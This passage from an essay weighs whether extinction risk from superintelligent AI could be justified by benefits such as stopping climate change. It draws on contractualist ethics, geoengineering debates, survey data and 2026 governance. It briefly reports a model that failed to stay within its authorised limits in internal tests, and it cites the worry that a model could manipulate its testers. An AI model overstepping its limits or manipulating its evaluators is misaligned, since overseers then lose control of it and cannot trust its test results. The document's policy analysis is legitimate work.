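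The answer is different for climate change. Suppose a stable climate would be worth one more year of life to a woman in Bangladesh with 40 years left, and nothing to a 60-year-old man in Zurich with 22 years left. At the superforecasters' extinction risk of 0.38%, an AI that was certain to stabilise the climate would give her about ten months on balance and take about one month from him, so her claim would outweigh his. If the AI had only a 30% chance of preventing 30% of the harm, she would lose about 23 days (own arithmetic), and neither would have any reason to accept the gamble.

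Even if the gamble on AI would benefit someone threatened by climate change, she could object that rich countries could pay for sea walls and clean power without risking her life. Contractualists compare an action with its alternatives, so this is a reasonable objection.

The *ex post* test is awkward to apply to extinction. The second vaccine will almost certainly kill somebody, but an AI with a 3% extinction risk will most likely kill nobody. The test easily permits the gamble if it counts a loss only when someone is almost certain to suffer it. Counting every possible loss in full would forbid the gamble, but it would also forbid driving. The natural solution is to discount each complaint by its probability, but that turns the *ex post* test into the *ex ante* one.

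Rüger thinks the *ex ante* test gives too much importance to ignorance. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. He can kill Zeta, who is in the only weak box, or fire at the other 25, whose stronger boxes will crack and leave them with slight but permanent injuries. Contractualists would save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, however, nobody knows who is in the weak one. Assuming an injured hostage's life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage then has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others (own arithmetic). Frick's test now permits you to choose the weak box, although Zeta's situation hasn't changed.

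*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes using the objective risk to each person instead of the risk as people see it. That might help Zeta but would be hard to apply to AI, because a finished system may already be safe or deadly without anybody knowing which.

Rüger's objection barely weakens the *ex ante* test in the case of extinction, which would kill everyone and so has no hidden victims like Zeta. The objection is more serious for smaller disasters. A company shouldn't be able to excuse a risk of an AI-assisted pandemic by saying that nobody knows yet who would die.

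The *ex ante* test also has trouble with compensation. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, it can't explain why we owe anything to the victims of a useful but risky practice. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, therefore suggests counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they live under. People often justify everyday risks partly by promising to compensate the victims, but no one could be compensated after extinction.

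People also differ in how much risk they can tolerate. Scharding (2020) argues that some of them could reasonably reject the limits on risk that contractualists propose, and suggests adjusting those limits to the population's average attitude toward risk. For a risk of extinction, that adjustment would bind cautious people to a bet they can't avoid. Buchak's advice to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude would protect them better, but it would deny the bet to people who are dying and would gladly take it.

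### Complaints from people not yet born

Contractualists disagree about whether preventing future lives wrongs anyone. Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argue that it doesn't, because people who never exist have no claim to be born. On this view, extinction would be wrong because of what it does to the people alive when it happens.

This makes the comparison with climate change lopsided. If we set aside the non-identity problem, a girl born into a very hot world in 2090 can complain about the emissions that heated it. If AI causes extinction before then, she will never exist to complain. The eight billion people the AI killed would still have the strongest possible complaint, so the theory wouldn't justify risking their lives to spare her the heat. But it would give much weaker grounds for objecting to an AI that only made everyone infertile.

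Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in these theories rules out a claim to be brought into existence. If they are right, contractualists can object to extinction on behalf of all the generations it would prevent. But contractualists then have to explain why a couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong the child they might have had. They could say that the couple's claim to decide how to live is stronger, but a company that risks extinction has no comparable claim.

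### The deaths that a ban would allow

People who would accept some risk have a strong reply, which is that other choices also endanger people without their consent. Rich countries didn't ask the poor before emitting carbon dioxide, and a government that banned superintelligence wouldn't ask each cancer patient the technology might have saved. If building superintelligence requires these people's consent, they can argue, then so does stopping it. Hansson concedes that when every option is risky and everyone claims a right to be free of the risks, requiring actual consent doesn't help us choose.

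The usual answer is that killing is worse than letting die. The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues in which one person dies and five live. In the first, you leave a man to drown because you are hurrying to save the five. In the second, you can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road. Most people think only the first is permissible. On this view, a company whose AI kills people does something worse than a government that leaves people to die of diseases AI might have cured.

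But a ban is more than a failure to help. If you hold back a man who is about to throw a rope to a drowning woman, she can fairly blame you for her death, and the advocate can say that a government holds back an AI company in the same way. The difference is that the company's rescue attempt might kill everyone else. Police who stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd haven't killed the patient inside, even if she dies because of the delay. A ban therefore wrongs the sick only if the rescue was permissible, so the advocate still has to show that the risk was acceptable.

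If causing a death is ten times as bad as allowing one, the break-even risk for preventing all 83 million climate deaths in Bressler's estimate falls from 1% to 0.1%. With the same weighting, if AI would save the 7.6% of people who will otherwise die in the next ten years, avoiding a ten-year delay would justify about 0.8 percentage points of extra extinction risk instead of 7.6 (own arithmetic). This weakens the medical case for building AI quickly but doesn't eliminate it. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and people who judge actions only by their results would reject it.

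Rich countries, however, are themselves causing many of the deaths from warming, so the factor of ten may apply to both sides, which would bring the break-even risk for the climate back to 1%. This is the best form of the argument from past emissions. But a duty to stop a harm you are causing doesn't entitle you to use a method that might kill everyone, least of all when safer methods are available. Big emitters can reduce the harm they do by burning less coal and paying for the damage, without putting the same people at further risk.

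### Solar geoengineering

The closest existing debate is about *solar geoengineering*, which would also risk harm to everybody to limit warming. In the best-known version, aircraft would spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo reflected sunlight in the same way and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so.

Clark (2023) contrasts the low cost of spraying with the trillions of dollars a year that a move to renewable energy would cost. She adds that scientists see spraying as a temporary way to manage risk, not as a replacement for cutting emissions. It wouldn't stop the oceans from acidifying, and some regions might do worse than others. If the spraying stopped suddenly while carbon dioxide levels were still high, much of the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two.

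Nobody could opt out of the effects of spraying the atmosphere to dim sunlight. Some critics conclude that spraying would be undemocratic, but Wong thinks this is too quick, because it assumes that everyone affected has to decide directly. In a representative democracy, people accept decisions they oppose if those decisions come from legitimate institutions. Some philosophers propose the same standard for geoengineering, with institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their rights. But no such institution exists for the whole world, and *Climate Engineering and the Future of Justice* treats the representation of affected communities as an open question.

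Governments have made little progress towards international oversight of geoengineering. In 2010, the members of the UN biodiversity convention adopted a non-binding decision against geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, with an exception for small experiments. In 2022, a group of academics proposed that governments agree never to use solar geoengineering. The Climate Overshoot Commission, which included several former heads of government, recommended in 2023 a moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments, but also called for more research. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, governments couldn't agree to set up a group of experts to study the subject. A private company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop the technology.

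Geoengineering is a hard case because refusing it may also harm people who never agreed to the warming. A farmer in Bangladesh might want the cooling but fear its effect on the monsoon. Yet most of its features make it easier to justify than superintelligence. People could start with a little spraying, measure the effects and gradually reduce it if they didn't like the results. Its failures would probably be uneven and partial, like those of warming, and it would act on the temperature directly. If spraying requires worldwide agreement, it is hard to justify letting a company risk extinction for the same purpose on its own authority. People desperate enough to take that risk for a stable climate should first explain why they wouldn't try geoengineering.

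Some critics also want the public to have a say before research begins, because they fear that research creates momentum towards deployment. This argument is stronger for AI, because a company has to run a model to test it, and Häggström points out that a model skilled at manipulation could manipulate its testers. Public consent just before release could therefore come too late.

### What people say they would accept

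The University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians and asked some of them about nearly the same trade as the one this report examines. Noetel reports that about half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. For somebody with 40 years left, accepting a 1% risk of death to gain 20 more would raise the expected years remaining to 59.4 (own arithmetic). The people who refused must therefore care about more than the length of their own lives, dislike gambling, or not believe the benefits would come. Noetel's article doesn't give the exact wording of the questions or the survey's definition of a catastrophe. In an earlier round, Australians ranked climate change above AI as a likely cause of human extinction, which makes the refusals more striking.

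In the same survey, 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support waiting as long as 50 years. Only 23% trusted technology companies to make AI safe.

The most quoted result is that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight. Noetel says that AI is at least 4,000 times more dangerous than that, based on expert forecasts. Airlines cause about 150 deaths a year, so 4,000 times the danger would mean an average of 600,000 deaths a year (own arithmetic), though AI would presumably kill far fewer in most years and might kill nearly everybody in one. Respondents may have been thinking about ordinary reliability rather than extinction.

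Other polls show the same unease but measure different things. Roy Morgan sent text messages to 3,543 Australian adults on 2–4 October 2025 and asked whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". 25% said yes, up from 20% in 2023 (Roy Morgan, *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves*, 2025). Respondents who said yes could have meant a risk of one in a million or one in two, so their answers are weak evidence of how much risk people would accept.

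Roy Morgan also found that 65% of respondents thought AI created more problems than it solved, and asked people for their reasons. Damage to the environment was among the five most common complaints, at 18%, but climate solutions weren't among the five most common reasons for liking AI. The claim that AI will save the climate doesn't seem to have reached many respondents.

Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. The group, which campaigns for regulation, calls this 46% "most" in its summary. Respondents worried mainly about jobs, privacy and crime. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends building public support for regulation around such everyday harms, including harms to mental health and relationships. That may well be good politics, but voters' support for AI rules that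 protect their jobs doesn't show what extinction risk they would accept.

Australians are also only about 0.3% of the world's population (own arithmetic). In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The question was about products, not superintelligence, but the differences suggest that the views of rich English-speaking countries may not represent those of humanity.

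In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, while 5% wanted it built as fast as possible.

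Critics object that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe before building one, so the ban might never end. The statement also doesn't specify how many people have to agree, or in which countries. But the demand for unusually strong evidence is reasonable, because people can fairly demand more certainty when the stakes are higher. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. You might say you know it isn't loaded, and still refuse to let somebody point it at your head and pull the trigger.

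### Who decides in late 2026

In practice, AI companies decide whether to take the risk. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A safety policy is meant to lead to such decisions, but OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and could have released the model anyway. The 2025 version of its policy allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

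The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could help a cautious director win an argument. But no court can enforce the accord, so a company that broke it would risk mainly its reputation and the government's displeasure.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. An official code of practice for the Act lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess, but under the code each company proposes its own standard for acceptable risk and justifies it to the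 regulator. Withdrawing a model from the EU market also might not stop its developer from using it in California.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. It covers disasters that could kill more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety policies and incident reports. Neither state requires developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model, and neither sets a maximum acceptable risk of extinction.
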